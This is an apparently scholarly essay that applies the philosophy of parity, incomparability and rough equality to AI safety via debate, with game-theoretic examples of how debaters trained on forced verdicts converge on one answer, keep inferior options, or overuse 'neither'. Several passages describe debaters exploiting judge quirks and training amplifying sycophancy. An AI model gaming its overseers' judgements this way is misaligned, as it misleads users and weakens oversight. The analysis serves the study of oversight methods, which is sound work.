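Rabinowicz represents parity with a set of permissible rankings. One option is better than another if it comes higher in every permissible ranking. Two options are on a par if each comes higher than the other in some permissible ranking. A permissible ranking may also leave some pairs of options unranked.

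For any pair of options, a person might prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no attitude. Each of these four responses may be permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. In four of them only one response is permissible, and these are "better", "worse", "equally good" and "incomparable". In another four, which all count as parity, preferring either option is permissible, whether or not indifference or having no attitude is too. The other seven have no ordinary names.

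Each defensible weight in the two-policy example gives one permissible ranking.

| Options compared | Permissible responses | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (0.2 added to both scores) and A | Prefer A+ | A+ is better |
| A and B | Prefer A, prefer B, or be indifferent | On a par |
| A+ and B | Prefer A+, prefer B, or be indifferent | On a par |
| A with 0.8 added to both scores, and B | Prefer the improved A, or be indifferent | One of the seven unnamed relations |
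| A with 0.9 added to both scores, and B | Prefer the improved A | The improved A is better |

Suppose two judges compare A and B. One gives liberty a weight of 0.45 and prefers B, by 6.2 points to 5.8. The other gives it a weight of 0.55 and prefers A by the same margin. On this model, neither judge is mistaken. Gert wrote that two equally informed people "could make different, but equally rational choices". But a judge who preferred A to A+ would be mistaken, because no defensible weight supports that preference.

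This holds only if the judges' verdicts express their preferences. If a verdict instead means "A is better than B", it implies that everyone who knows the policies ought to prefer A, which is false. The opposite verdict is false for the same reason. So two judges can have faultless preferences and still both make false claims about which policy is better.

The model uses the same range of weights as the indeterminacy view, but the two differ in what the weights represent. If the weights are ways of making the word "better" precise, the claim "A is better than B" is neither true nor false. If they are different degrees to which a reasonable person may care about liberty, the claim is false, because nobody has to care about liberty enough to prefer A. The numbers are the same on both interpretations, so which one is right depends on whether people who disagree about the weight mean different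 things by "better" or care about liberty to different degrees.

Gert first tried to represent these permissions differently, by giving each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. One option was better than another if the bottom of its range was above the top of the other's. This model fails for the policies. Let B+ be B with 0.2 added to both scores. A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, but nothing else in the group of four is better than anything else. Since A+ isn't better than B, the top of B's range must be at least as high as the bottom of A+'s. The bottom of B+'s range is above the top of B's, and the bottom of A+'s is above the top of A's, so the bottom of B+'s range is also above the top of A's. The model therefore implies that B+ is better than A, which it isn't.

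Chang thinks no model using ranges will work, and gives an example with fruit juice. Apple, orange and pineapple juice might be on a par in taste. A mixture of apple and orange might be better than either alone without being better than pineapple, and the same might be true of the other two mixtures. She proves that, on plausible assumptions, ranges can't represent this pattern. Rabinowicz's model avoids the problem by ranking all the options together, one weight at a time.

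Another difficulty is how to define a preference. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, then anyone who has to choose between incomparable options seems to show a preference that, by definition, they shouldn't have. Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2011) therefore treats a preference as favouring one option to a greater degree than another. On this account, a judge who names A the winner because the rules require a winner need not prefer A.

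### Where Chang differs

Chang rejects this way of explaining value. She thinks how two options compare is a separate question from how we should respond to them, even if the answers are closely connected. At one point Gert defines the "better" option as the one we would be mistaken not to choose. Chang objects that this rules out by definition the view that it is sometimes acceptable to settle for less than the best. She doesn't hold that view, but she thinks we need an argument against it.

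This objection is strong against a definition in terms of choice but weaker against Rabinowicz's later account, since someone could favour the best option most and still reasonably settle for another.

She also complains that Gert's definition of parity includes incomparable options, because choosing either of two such options isn't a mistake. Rabinowicz can separate parity from incomparability, but only by defining incomparability very strictly. Raz thinks a person may reasonably favour either a career in law or one in music. If so, the two careers are on a par by Rabinowicz's definition, although Raz calls them incomparable. Raz and Rabinowicz would describe the choice in almost the same way, and much of their disagreement is about which name to use.

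Chang denies that parity is just a pattern of permissions, so her disagreement with Raz isn't verbal in this way. In *Parity* (Chang 2016) she calls parity a basic relation, one that can't be built out of others. She also thinks it shows that standard decision theory leaves out an attitude, since a person who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them can regard them as on a par. Gert and Rabinowicz explain parity without any such attitude.

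Chang treats the dispute between Jack and Jill over whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative as a real disagreement. On her account, if the two artists are on a par, anyone who ranks one above the other is wrong. On Rabinowicz's model, Jack and Jill can each prefer a different artist, and once they agree on which weightings are defensible, they have nothing left to settle. Chang's account better explains why they keep arguing, but it doesn't explain what they would learn by arguing further if neither artist was more creative.

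### Rough equality and imprecise equality

Other philosophers call options like these roughly equal, which sounds more familiar than parity. In its ordinary sense, though, rough equality is compatible with trichotomy. As Carlson notes, someone who accepts only the three usual relations can say that two options are roughly equal when they are exactly equal or one is only slightly better. Rough equality conflicts with trichotomy only if two options can be roughly equal when neither is even slightly better and they aren't exactly equal.

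James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), used the small-improvement argument to support a notion of this kind. According to Chang, Griffin thinks we should treat roughly equal options as we treat equally good ones. This advice is sensible when options are close in value, since we can't lose much by picking either. At the defensible weights, policies A and B never differ by more than 0.8 points, so it may be reasonable to call them roughly equal.

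Two options can be on a par without being close in value. If every weight from 0.01 to 0.99 were defensible, A could be ahead or behind by as much as 3.92 points, on scores between 4 and 8. The policies would still be on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, but it would be odd to call them roughly equal, and someone who cared about liberty would have good reason to object to tossing a coin. The difference between rough equality and parity therefore matters when a lot depends on the choice. Messerli and Reuter's survey results don't help to decide between the two, since they took their findings to fit either.

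Parfit's view is closer to Chang's. He held that comparisons can be imprecise, and Chang counts six relations in his account. One option can be precisely better than another, precisely worse or exactly equal, or it can be roughly better, roughly worse or roughly equal. Others call rough equality "imprecise equality". Parfit therefore adds an imprecise version of each of the three familiar relations, whereas Chang adds one new relation and denies that imprecision explains it.

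The policies illustrate Parfit's distinction. A+ is better than A by exactly 0.2 at every weight. If we add 0.9 to both of A's scores, the result is also better than B at every weight, but by anything from 0.1 to 1.7 points, so it is natural to call the difference imprecise. Because one option is better, the two are not on a par. Parfit's account therefore includes imprecise differences, which Chang's list of four relations doesn't mention.

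Where neither option is better, though, the two accounts differ much less. Both allow that slightly improving one option may not make it better than the other. According to Chang, Parfit thought that we should treat imprecisely equal options like incomparable ones, and she disagrees because of the role she gives to parity in a series of choices. If Boot is right that parity and incomparability call for the same choices, someone choosing between two policies would get the same answer from Chang as from Parfit.

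Chang (2021), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that parity can solve a problem that imprecision can't fully solve. Parfit imagined a series of possible worlds, beginning with one in which many people have excellent lives. Each later world has many more people, all slightly less well off, and seems better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last world, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, is better than the first. Parfit found this conclusion repugnant.

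Chang proposes that at some point in the series a world is on a par with the one before it rather than better, so the series no longer shows that the last world is better than the first. She thinks this preserves the attractive idea that a large enough gain in numbers can make up for a small loss in quality. Incomparability or imprecise equality would also block the conclusion that the last world is better, so the argument for parity depends on whether it better preserves the idea about numbers and quality. Chang must also hold that betterness can give way to parity from one world to the next, while comparability never gives way to incomparability from one sculptor to the next. These claims are consistent, but someone who accepts a break in the series of worlds may see less reason to rule one out in the series of sculptors.

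### The cost to transitivity

In *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?*, Hsieh (2007) argues that accepting a fourth relation, whether we call it "on a par" or "roughly equal", has a serious drawback, because it means giving up the transitivity of "at least as good as".

The two policies show how this could happen. Suppose that an option is at least as good as another whenever it is better, equally good or on a par. Then:

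1. A is at least as good as B, because they are on a par.
2. B is at least as good as A+, because they are on a par.
3. If "at least as good as" is transitive, A is at least as good as A+.
4. But A+ is better than A.

Someone who believes in parity can avoid the contradiction by using "at least as good as" only for "better or equally good". Steps 1 and 2 are then false, and transitivity still holds. In Rabinowicz's model, for instance, if at every weight one option scores higher than a second and the second scores higher than a third, then the first scores higher than the third at every weight.

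If parity doesn't count as a way of being at least as good, then A is not as good as B, even though B isn't better than A. Dorr and colleagues argued that ordinary speakers treat "not as good as" as implying "worse than", and that implication fails here. If parity did count, the implication would survive, but transitivity wouldn't. So a believer in parity has to give up either the transitivity of "at least as good as" or some everyday inferences that seem just as secure. Anyone who thinks that A and B are incomparable has to give up those inferences too.

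Hsieh argues that we can explain justified choice without adding parity as a fourth relation. The argument addresses comparativists, who think that how options compare determines which one we rationally ought to choose. Many of them have resisted incomparability because it seemed to make justified choice impossible. Hsieh holds that we can justify a choice between incomparable options on grounds that comparativists can accept. If Hsieh is right, Chang loses her practical reason for believing in parity, though she can still appeal to the intuition that two nearly identical philosophers must be comparable.

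## What a debate decides when the judge cannot rank the answers

Suppose Alice argues for policy A and Bob argues for policy B, and the rules require the judge to name a winner. The judge knows every relevant fact and has heard the best arguments on both sides, but still can't rank the policies. Whether the verdict can be correct depends on why the judge can't rank them.

### What a forced verdict can get right

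If the answers have a ranking that the judge cannot see, one of the two verdicts is almost certainly correct, but the judge may only be able to guess which.

On this account, about half of the judge's guesses are wrong, and the debaters learn from them. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which cooperating debaters who never receive a wrong verdict can expect to make fewer than nine mistakes, however long they train. Once some verdicts are wrong, the debaters can expect to make at least three mistakes for every two wrong verdicts, whatever strategy they use. This is a worst case, and debaters may make fewer mistakes in ordinary training.

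If the comparison is indeterminate, a verdict for A is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect, and the same is true of Alice's claim that A is better. The guarantees of completeness and soundness cover only correct and incorrect claims, so they don't apply here. Alice can still defend some claims that are definitely true, such as that A is better at every weight above 0.5. But that supports a verdict for A only if the judge has a reason to prefer those weights.

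Under parity, rough equality or incomparability, "A is better" and "B is better" are both false. Each debater then has to defend a falsehood against an equally able opponent, which debate is supposed to make difficult. Bob can show that A's lead on liberty doesn't make it better overall, and Alice can show the same about B's lead on welfare. If both succeed, the verdict has to depend on something other than the policies' value, such as who spoke last or whose speech was clearer.

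The judge could still have a good reason to name Alice the winner. If the judge is told to reward useful true statements, Alice may have made more of them. But that verdict compares only the speeches. A system that learns from it to answer "A" has learned to say something false about the policies.

The harm is small if A and B are roughly equal, but it can be large if they are on a par or incomparable. Boot thinks the difference between parity and incomparability does not matter to someone choosing between A and B.

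### Which options may be chosen

Someone who can't learn which policy is better may still want to know which policies it would be reasonable to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standards for this, which Amartya Sen distinguished. Under optimisation, a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative. Under maximisation, it is enough that no alternative is better. In symbols, where ≽ means "is at least as good as", an option x meets each standard when

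optimisation: ∀y (x ≽ y)

maximisation: ¬∃y (y ≻ x).

An option that meets the second standard is called maximal. Suppose the available policies are A, B and A+, which is A with its small improvement, and B is on a par with the other two. No policy meets the first standard, because neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other. Only A+ and B meet the second, so they are correct answers to "Which may I choose?" and A is not.

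A debate can find the maximal options if we slightly change the argument about holidays. Alice names an option, Bob names a rival, and Bob wins only if his option is better than hers. If Alice opens with A, Bob wins by naming A+. If she opens with A+ or B, she wins because no option is better. So the openings that guarantee Alice a win are exactly the maximal options.

The judge now only has to recognise whether Bob's option is better than Alice's, not rank every pair. One debater still wins and the other loses, but the verdict is now about a claim that is true or false even when the options are on a par.

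The accounts of hard comparisons disagree about A+ and B, but all of them exclude A.

| Account | "A+ is better than B" | What may be chosen from A+, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ranking | True or false, though perhaps nobody knows which | The better of A+ and B, or either if they are exactly equal |
| Indeterminacy | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | Definitely not A, but it may be indeterminate whether A+ or B |
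| Parity or rough equality | False, as is "B is better than A+" | A+ or B |
| Incomparability | False, as is "B is better than A+" | A+ or B under maximisation |

Chang would dispute the last row, because she thinks there is no rational answer about incomparable options. Philosophers who think it can be reasonable to choose a good enough option would raise the opposite objection, since A might be good enough even though A+ is better.

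Maximality is also a weak standard. The wider the range of defensible weights, the more options are maximal. A debate that leaves twenty options gives the asker little help, though there is good reason to reject the ones it eliminated.

### How a slight lean becomes a uniform answer

Developers usually train debaters by asking for the best answer and rewarding whoever wins, rather than by asking "Which may I choose?" and having the judge check for better rivals. Two examples with invented win percentages show what debaters could learn when the judge must pick a winner between options it can't rank. In both, each debater names an option without knowing the other's answer, and the percentages already include the effect of the arguments that follow. If both name the same option, each wins half the time.

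In the first example, A and B are on a par and both are better than C. The judge always recognises that C is worse. The judge has no basis for choosing between A and B, but the wording of the case for A sounds slightly better, so A wins 60% of the time. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

| Debater's answer | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers B | Opponent answers C |
|---|---|---|---|
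| A | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Answering C is worse than answering A or B whatever the opponent does, so both debaters learn to avoid it, and debate correctly eliminates C. Once C is gone, answering A is always ten percentage points better than answering B, so they learn to avoid B as well. The only equilibrium is for both to answer A every time.

The size of the lean doesn't change this result. If A won 51% of the time, always answering A would still be the only equilibrium. The debaters could keep giving both answers only if A won exactly 50% of the time.

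Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If no two answers are exactly tied and one answer beats each of the others more than half the time, always giving that answer is the only equilibrium. They study a training method from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), in which two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer. The models don't exchange arguments, but debaters choosing their opening answers face the same incentives.

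In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to how it behaved before this training, which makes the result less extreme. If a model starts out answering A and B equally often, and τ is the strength of the penalty, the odds of A over B at equilibrium are e^(0.1/τ) to 1, where 0.1 is A's ten-point advantage. The model answers A about 73% of the time when τ is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when τ is 0.02. Liu, Long and colleagues report that the penalty is typically small.

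A judge's slight preference for one answer can also become a fixed verdict before the debaters learn anything. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If the human judge picks A over B 60% of the time and the model always returns the likelier verdict, A will win 100% of the debates the model judges between them.

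Always answering A does no harm to someone who wants one reasonable option, because A is maximal, but it matters more when many people ask. If A is a career in law and B is a career in music, a quirk of wording would send everyone towards law, and people who noticed that the system never recommends music might conclude that law is better. Liu, Long and colleagues worry that a model that gives only one response suppresses minority preferences, especially when people ask for opinions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) likewise warns that poor training signals on subjective questions risk amplifying biases and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

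The lean can arise without any influence from wording. Suppose each judge weighs liberty and welfare carefully, and the judges' weights on liberty are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. A+ then beats A every time and beats B 62.5% of the time, so the only equilibrium is always to answer A+. B is never the answer, even though it is as permissible as A+ and every verdict reflects a defensible weight. Forced verdicts therefore tend to eliminate the options that are worse than some alternative, and then all but one of the rest.

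### How an inferior option can survive

The second example is less reassuring. The debaters keep option A, which they should drop because A+ always beats it. Forced verdicts favour A over B 60% of the time, but also favour B over A+ 60% of the time. Perhaps A+ takes longer to describe, which makes it less appealing to the judge when compared with B.

| Debater's answer | Opponent answers A+ | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers B |
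|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| A | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Each of the three answers loses to one of the others more often than it wins, so no single answer is safe. The debaters have to choose among them at random, as in rock, paper, scissors.

It helps to find the mix using margins, meaning the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The margin is 1 for A+ over A, 0.2 for A over B, and 0.2 for B over A+. Both debaters have the same options and the same judge, so neither has an advantage. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the value of such a game is always 0.

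All three answers must be in use at equilibrium. If the debaters used only two, the one that usually beats the other would replace it, and the missing answer would then beat the one that was left. Each answer must also break even, since otherwise a debater would gain by giving the more successful ones more often. If the opponent answers A+, A and B with probabilities p, q and r, the expected margins are therefore

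A+: q − 0.2r = 0

A: 0.2r − p = 0

B: 0.2p − 0.2q = 0.

The first two equations give p = q = r/5. The probabilities add up to 1, so r/5 + r/5 + r = 1 and r = 5/7. At equilibrium, each debater answers B with probability 5/7, A+ with probability 1/7, and A with probability 1/7.

The debaters thus recommend A as often as A+, although A+ is better and the judge always recognizes this. They still choose A because it usually beats B, their most common answer, while A+ usually loses to B. The closer both 60% figures are to 50%, the less often the debaters choose A. At 51%, they would answer A about 2% of the time and B about 96% of the time. At 75%, they would answer A 25% of the time.

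Judges with consistent rankings could not produce these verdicts, because anyone who ranks A+ above A and A above B must also rank A+ above B. If every judge ranks A+ above A and 60% rank A above B, then at least 60% should favour A+ over B, but in the example only 40% do. If each judge's three verdicts are fixed, at least 20% of the judges must favour A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

More generally, when every judge has a consistent ranking, debaters at equilibrium never choose an option that all the judges rank below the same alternative. The alternative does at least as well against every other option and always wins when the two meet, so a debater would gain by switching to it. The second example is therefore a warning about judges whose verdicts on different pairs don't fit a single ranking.

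Such shifts are more likely when a judge is forced to decide a hard comparison, because the judge has no ranking to follow. The cycle has the same structure as the swaps that left someone with lukewarm tea instead of hot. Chang's remedy was to make each choice fit with earlier ones, but a judge who sees only one debate may not know that someone else preferred B to A+ yesterday.

The order of play matters too. If Alice answers first and Bob replies, she will open with A+ or B, each of which wins 40% of the time, and never with A, which always loses to A+. Developers who showed users only Alice's opening answers would therefore never recommend A, the inferior option, although Bob would still use it to reply to B.

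Cycles can also arise among judges who are each consistent. If a third of them rank three options X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. All three options survive at equilibrium, which Liu, Long and colleagues welcome because it preserves a variety of answers.

How often one option beats every other depends on the number of options. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, report evidence that most real elections have such a winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters, in which there was a winner of this kind 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if people's rankings vary at random in certain ways, the chance of such a winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. A debate about three policies is therefore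 likely to end with a single answer, while an open question with thousands of possible answers is more likely to end with several.

### Why the proofs do not cover these cases

None of this contradicts the theorems about debate, because their assumptions exclude it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgement as a function

O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1},

which takes a question written as n binary digits and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The same question always gets the same answer, so a judge who favours A 60% of the time doesn't fit the model. The paper acknowledges that many tasks have "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions", but each question that reaches the judge still gets a definite yes or no.

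A yes-or-no function can still allow for parity. If A and B are on a par, the correct answer to both "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" is no, and the function can return no for each question. It rules out parity only if we use it to answer "Which is better?", with 1 standing for A and 0 for B, because a "no" to A then counts as a "yes" to B.

The function O also defines which claims are correct. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for the judge, that claim is correct if O returns 1. If a judge always says "yes" when asked whether A is better, the proof treats A as better, whether or not liberty and welfare determine which answer is better.

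Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, make a related assumption. In their model, a true scenario determines which arguments each debater can use. They expect the debater on the right side to generally have more and better arguments, so good judging rules are likely to lead to the right choice. If neither side is right, neither debater can count on that advantage.

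A third model, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), allows judges to disagree by treating each human judgement as a random draw. It covers yes-or-no procedures that consult these judgements, and requires them to say "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. The protocol ensures that an honest defender of a correct "yes" wins at least 3/5 of the time, while a defender of an incorrect "yes" wins at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

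If the procedure is to ask one rater whether A is better than B, and raters say "yes" 60% of the time, the question falls between the two thresholds and the guarantee doesn't apply. But it is easy to move the question out of the gap. A procedure that asks five independent raters and follows the majority will say "yes" with probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683,

which is just above 2/3. If the lean were 51%, the procedure would need several hundred raters, but it could still pass. The thresholds therefore exclude some ways of asking about A and B without excluding hard comparisons themselves.

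In that case, the protocol would verify that most raters say "yes". This is a fact about the raters, and it could be true even if A and B are on a par.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that separates the two kinds of claim. A researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that a human would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. She only has to predict how people will judge the study, not show that it is definitely flawed. An honest debater could likewise say that 60% of raters would pick A over B. That can be true under any account of hard comparisons, but someone choosing a policy may reasonably object that it doesn't tell them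 which one to choose.

### A limit of debate or a badly put question?

A defender of debate can reply that "Which is better, A or B?" assumes that one of them is. If that assumption is false, an honest debater can't defend either answer, and no other method of supervision could find a correct one. The same is true if someone asks whether Lyon or Marseille is the capital of France. The remedy is to ask a different question. If A and B are on a par, "Is A better than B?" has a correct answer, and so does "May I choose B?" If the comparison is indeterminate, we can ask whether A is definitely better, and the answer is no. Debate can handle all of these questions in principle, and it can still show that C is worse than both A and B.

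A critic will reply that users can't be expected to know which questions are badly posed. Whether one policy is better than another is often what they want to find out, and "Where should I go on vacation?" is an ordinary question. The developers, not the user, decide that the judge must name a winner. If their system recommends A every time, the user cannot tell whether A was better than B or only sounded better to the judges.

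Two papers about AI training in general support the critic. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose, without letting them report that two options are incomparable. It calls the current procedure "flawed from the start" and adds that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than fully rational. The circular verdicts in the second example could mislead developers in this way. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that such data can't reveal what people value when choices are hard, because there is no preference to reveal. A 60% lean looks the same whether it comes from wording, from different weights on liberty or from weak evidence of a hidden ranking.

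When two options are on a par, neither is better, so the defender is right that a forced verdict's failure to find the better one is not evidence against argument as a way of finding the truth. But this defence applies to debates in which someone has chosen the question carefully. The critic is objecting to training, where the same rule applies to every question. A debater rewarded for winning has no reason to point out that a question was badly put unless the rules let it win by doing so.

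Better wording would also help less if there is a hidden ranking. "Which is better?" would then be a good question, and an answer to "Is there good evidence that A is better?" would not tell the person what they wanted to know. Debate does have a limit in that case, but any other method that relies on the same evidence and arguments would have the same one.

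## Letting a debater answer that neither option is better

A debater who must call one option better sometimes has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues allowed another answer in their original proposal, where they wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that nobody can answer with confidence because Alaska and Bali are "too dissimilar to compare". Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali, and his reply would fail if Alice could name an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable with it.

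Suppose Bob mentions Bali's warm sea and Alice mentions Alaska's glaciers. If the judge can't weigh one against the other, Alice's answer stands. But if Bob points out that Bali costs half as much, and Alice can only reply that Alaska's airport has shorter queues, the judge can weigh those two against each other and Bob wins.

The judge has to consider the size of each policy's advantages as well as their kind. Policy C, which scored 5 on liberty and 0 on welfare, beats policy B by one point on liberty but loses to it by eight on welfare. A judge who considered only that liberty and welfare are incomparable would accept "neither", although B is better under every defensible weighting of the two values.

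Irving and colleagues use board games to explain when ignorance is justified. Suppose a debate has room for 100 moves, and Alice says that a game will go on too long for the debate to show who wins. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. The existence of very long games doesn't help Alice if Bob can avoid them. Professional games of Go, for example, hardly ever last more than 400 moves, though people can construct games that last over 10⁴⁷. Similarly, a trade-off that the judge can't settle justifies "neither" only if settling it could change the verdict.

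### Ignorance or a finding

Someone who believes in a hidden ranking would call Alice's answer an admission of ignorance. On that view, one of the two places is almost certainly better, so the honest answer is "I don't know which".

A defender of parity would object that "I don't know which is better" suggests that one option is better. If Chang's appointments committee was right that neither Eunice nor Janice had more philosophical talent, that answer would misreport its finding. Raz would make the same objection about two careers he considers incomparable. On the indeterminacy view, "I don't know" is wrong because there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of, but "neither is better" doesn't fit either, because it isn't definitely true.

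| Account | "Neither is better" | "Nobody can show that either is better" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ranking | False, unless the options tie exactly | True if no evidence could reveal the ranking |
| Indeterminacy | Indeterminate | True |
| Parity or rough equality | True | True |
| Incomparability | True | True |

Developers who don't want to take sides could therefore have judges reward the weaker claim that nobody can show either option to be better. But that claim leaves open whether one option is in fact better. The user may want to know this, because it may be worth looking for more evidence before choosing if one is better and nobody knows which yet, but further research is a waste of time if neither is.

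### A refuge from hard questions

"Neither" is a tempting answer to any hard question, because a debater can give it without knowing anything about the options, and a cautious judge may find it wise. Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that we can never know anything for certain. Their safeguard is that Alice has to argue for her ignorance while Bob argues against it.

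Whether this is enough depends on the judge. Suppose the debaters may answer "A", "B" or "neither". If "neither" beats each of the other answers more than half the time on some question, the only equilibrium is for both debaters always to say "neither", just as a slight lean towards A led them both always to say "A". If A is better and "A" beats both other answers more than half the time, the debaters learn to say "A". So a judge can make many mistakes in single debates and still train the debaters well, as long as the judge is right more often than not on each question. But a judge who accepts "neither" 55% of the time when A is slightly better would teach the debaters always to answer "neither" to such questions.

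Overuse of "neither" is easier to detect than underuse. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if Alice admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice when she should admit ignorance but doesn't, if Bob can't win by pointing it out. Developers could also test for overuse by including pairs such as A+ and A, for which "neither" is definitely wrong. To test for underuse this way, they would first have to agree on which options have no ranking.

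If a debater says "I don't know" to many similar questions, that might be evidence that it really can't answer this one reliably. Irving, in a reply collected in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, says this would require some reason to think the questions are about equally difficult, and admits to not knowing how to formalise that assumption usefully. This seems no easier for questions about values, since a debater could be right to say "neither" about law and music but wrong to say it about law and accountancy.

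### A small-improvement test inside the debate

The small-improvement argument gives Alice a way to support "neither" with evidence that the judge can check:

1. The judge compares A with B and can't say that either is better.
2. Alice describes A+, a slightly improved version of A, and the judge agrees that A+ is better than A.
3. The judge compares A+ with B.
4. If the judge now prefers A+, A and B were probably tied or nearly so. If the judge still can't choose, Alice argues that A and B were not equally good.

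Bob can reply that the judge wasn't paying attention and had forgotten the improvement by the time B came up again. Alice can answer by reminding the judge of the improvement and repeating the comparison. She can also try the same improvement on two similar options. If extra holidays settle the judge's choice between two law firms but not between law and music, inattention is a poor explanation for the second result.

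Messerli and Reuter's survey, in which extra holidays settled the choice for 84.7% of undecided people in the easy case and 21.4% in the hard one, gives a rough idea of how much a single test is worth. Suppose that half the pairs in a set of debates are like the two law firms and half are like law and art. Of the judges who stayed undecided after the improvement, about 84% would then be looking at a hard pair:

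0.786 / (0.786 + 0.153) ≈ 0.84.

That is good evidence, but Alice would want to repeat the test with other improvements.

Bob's other explanation, ignorance, is harder to rule out. If the judge's uncertainty is larger than the improvement, the judge will stay undecided even if there is a ranking, as with the two jars of coins. A debate has an advantage over a survey here, because Alice can challenge Bob to produce the missing fact, and Bob would win by producing it. For example, he might show that few musicians keep working past forty, and the judge might then rank law above music. If Bob is a capable debater and finds nothing that changes the judge's mind, ordinary ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. But his failure isn't evidence against a ranking that no fact or argument could reveal.

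The test therefore separates exact ties from hard comparisons. Together with Bob's search, it can also show when a judge was undecided only because they lacked information. It can't distinguish an undiscoverable ranking from indeterminacy, parity, rough equality or incomparability, because a fully informed judge could remain undecided in step 3 in any of these cases.

Alice could also cheat by choosing an improvement so small that it would rarely change anyone's mind. A better rule would have her state a maximum size in advance and let Bob pick any improvement up to it. With the two policies, she could claim that adding up to 0.8 to both of A's scores would never make it better than B. If Bob found an addition in that range that did, he would win.

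The user also learns more from an answer in this form than from "neither", because the size of the improvement needed shows roughly how much may depend on the choice.

### Cases that small errors would overturn

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also lets Bob attack Alice's case as too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if it is.

Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, says which of them are true, and combines them by a simple rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Bob can then either show that the result is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick one sub-claim for her to break up in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

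Suppose Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the assumption, no more than half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. All of those are among the two-thirds that she counted in her favour. If Bob picks one of the papers in that group at random, his chance of catching a false one is at least

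(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, the chance that he has missed every error is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him reject her case without checking any of them.

The rule uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If Alice's claim is false and Bob chooses sub-claims optimally, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. In the example, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support Alice and 50 when only 50 of 99 do. Developers set a limit on ρ, and over d rounds Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, that probability is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim had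 99 sub-claims, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims.

An argument can fail this test even though its conclusion is true. For example, exactly 50 of the 99 papers may support the assumption. The rule excludes the argument because nobody could verify it easily, and because people have reason to distrust a fragile argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step.

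That paper isn't about hard comparisons, so what follows about the two policies is an inference. Suppose Alice says that A is better because the correct weight on liberty is 0.51. If she is wrong by even 0.02, B may be better. The claim that neither is better requires only that some defensible weights lie above 0.5 and others below it. If Alice makes that claim and says the defensible range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, she could be wrong about either limit by 0.09 and the claim would still be true.

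The answer "neither" is also hard to defend near the edge of the range. If we add 0.79 to both of A's scores, B wins only at weights below about 0.401. Both "neither is better" and "the improved A is better" then depend on whether weights between 0.4 and 0.401 are defensible. Hardly anyone could judge that, so a debater has a weak case for either answer.

The protocol's own measure gives a similar result. Suppose 99 well-informed people each settle on a weight, 50 of them above 0.5 and 49 below.

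| How the weights divide | Claim and agreed rule | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 favour A, 49 favour B | "A is better", if a majority of the weights favour it | 50 |
| 50 favour A, 49 favour B | "Neither is better", if at least 10 weights favour each | about 2.4 |
| 89 favour A, 10 favour B | "Neither is better", by the same rule | about 11.1 |

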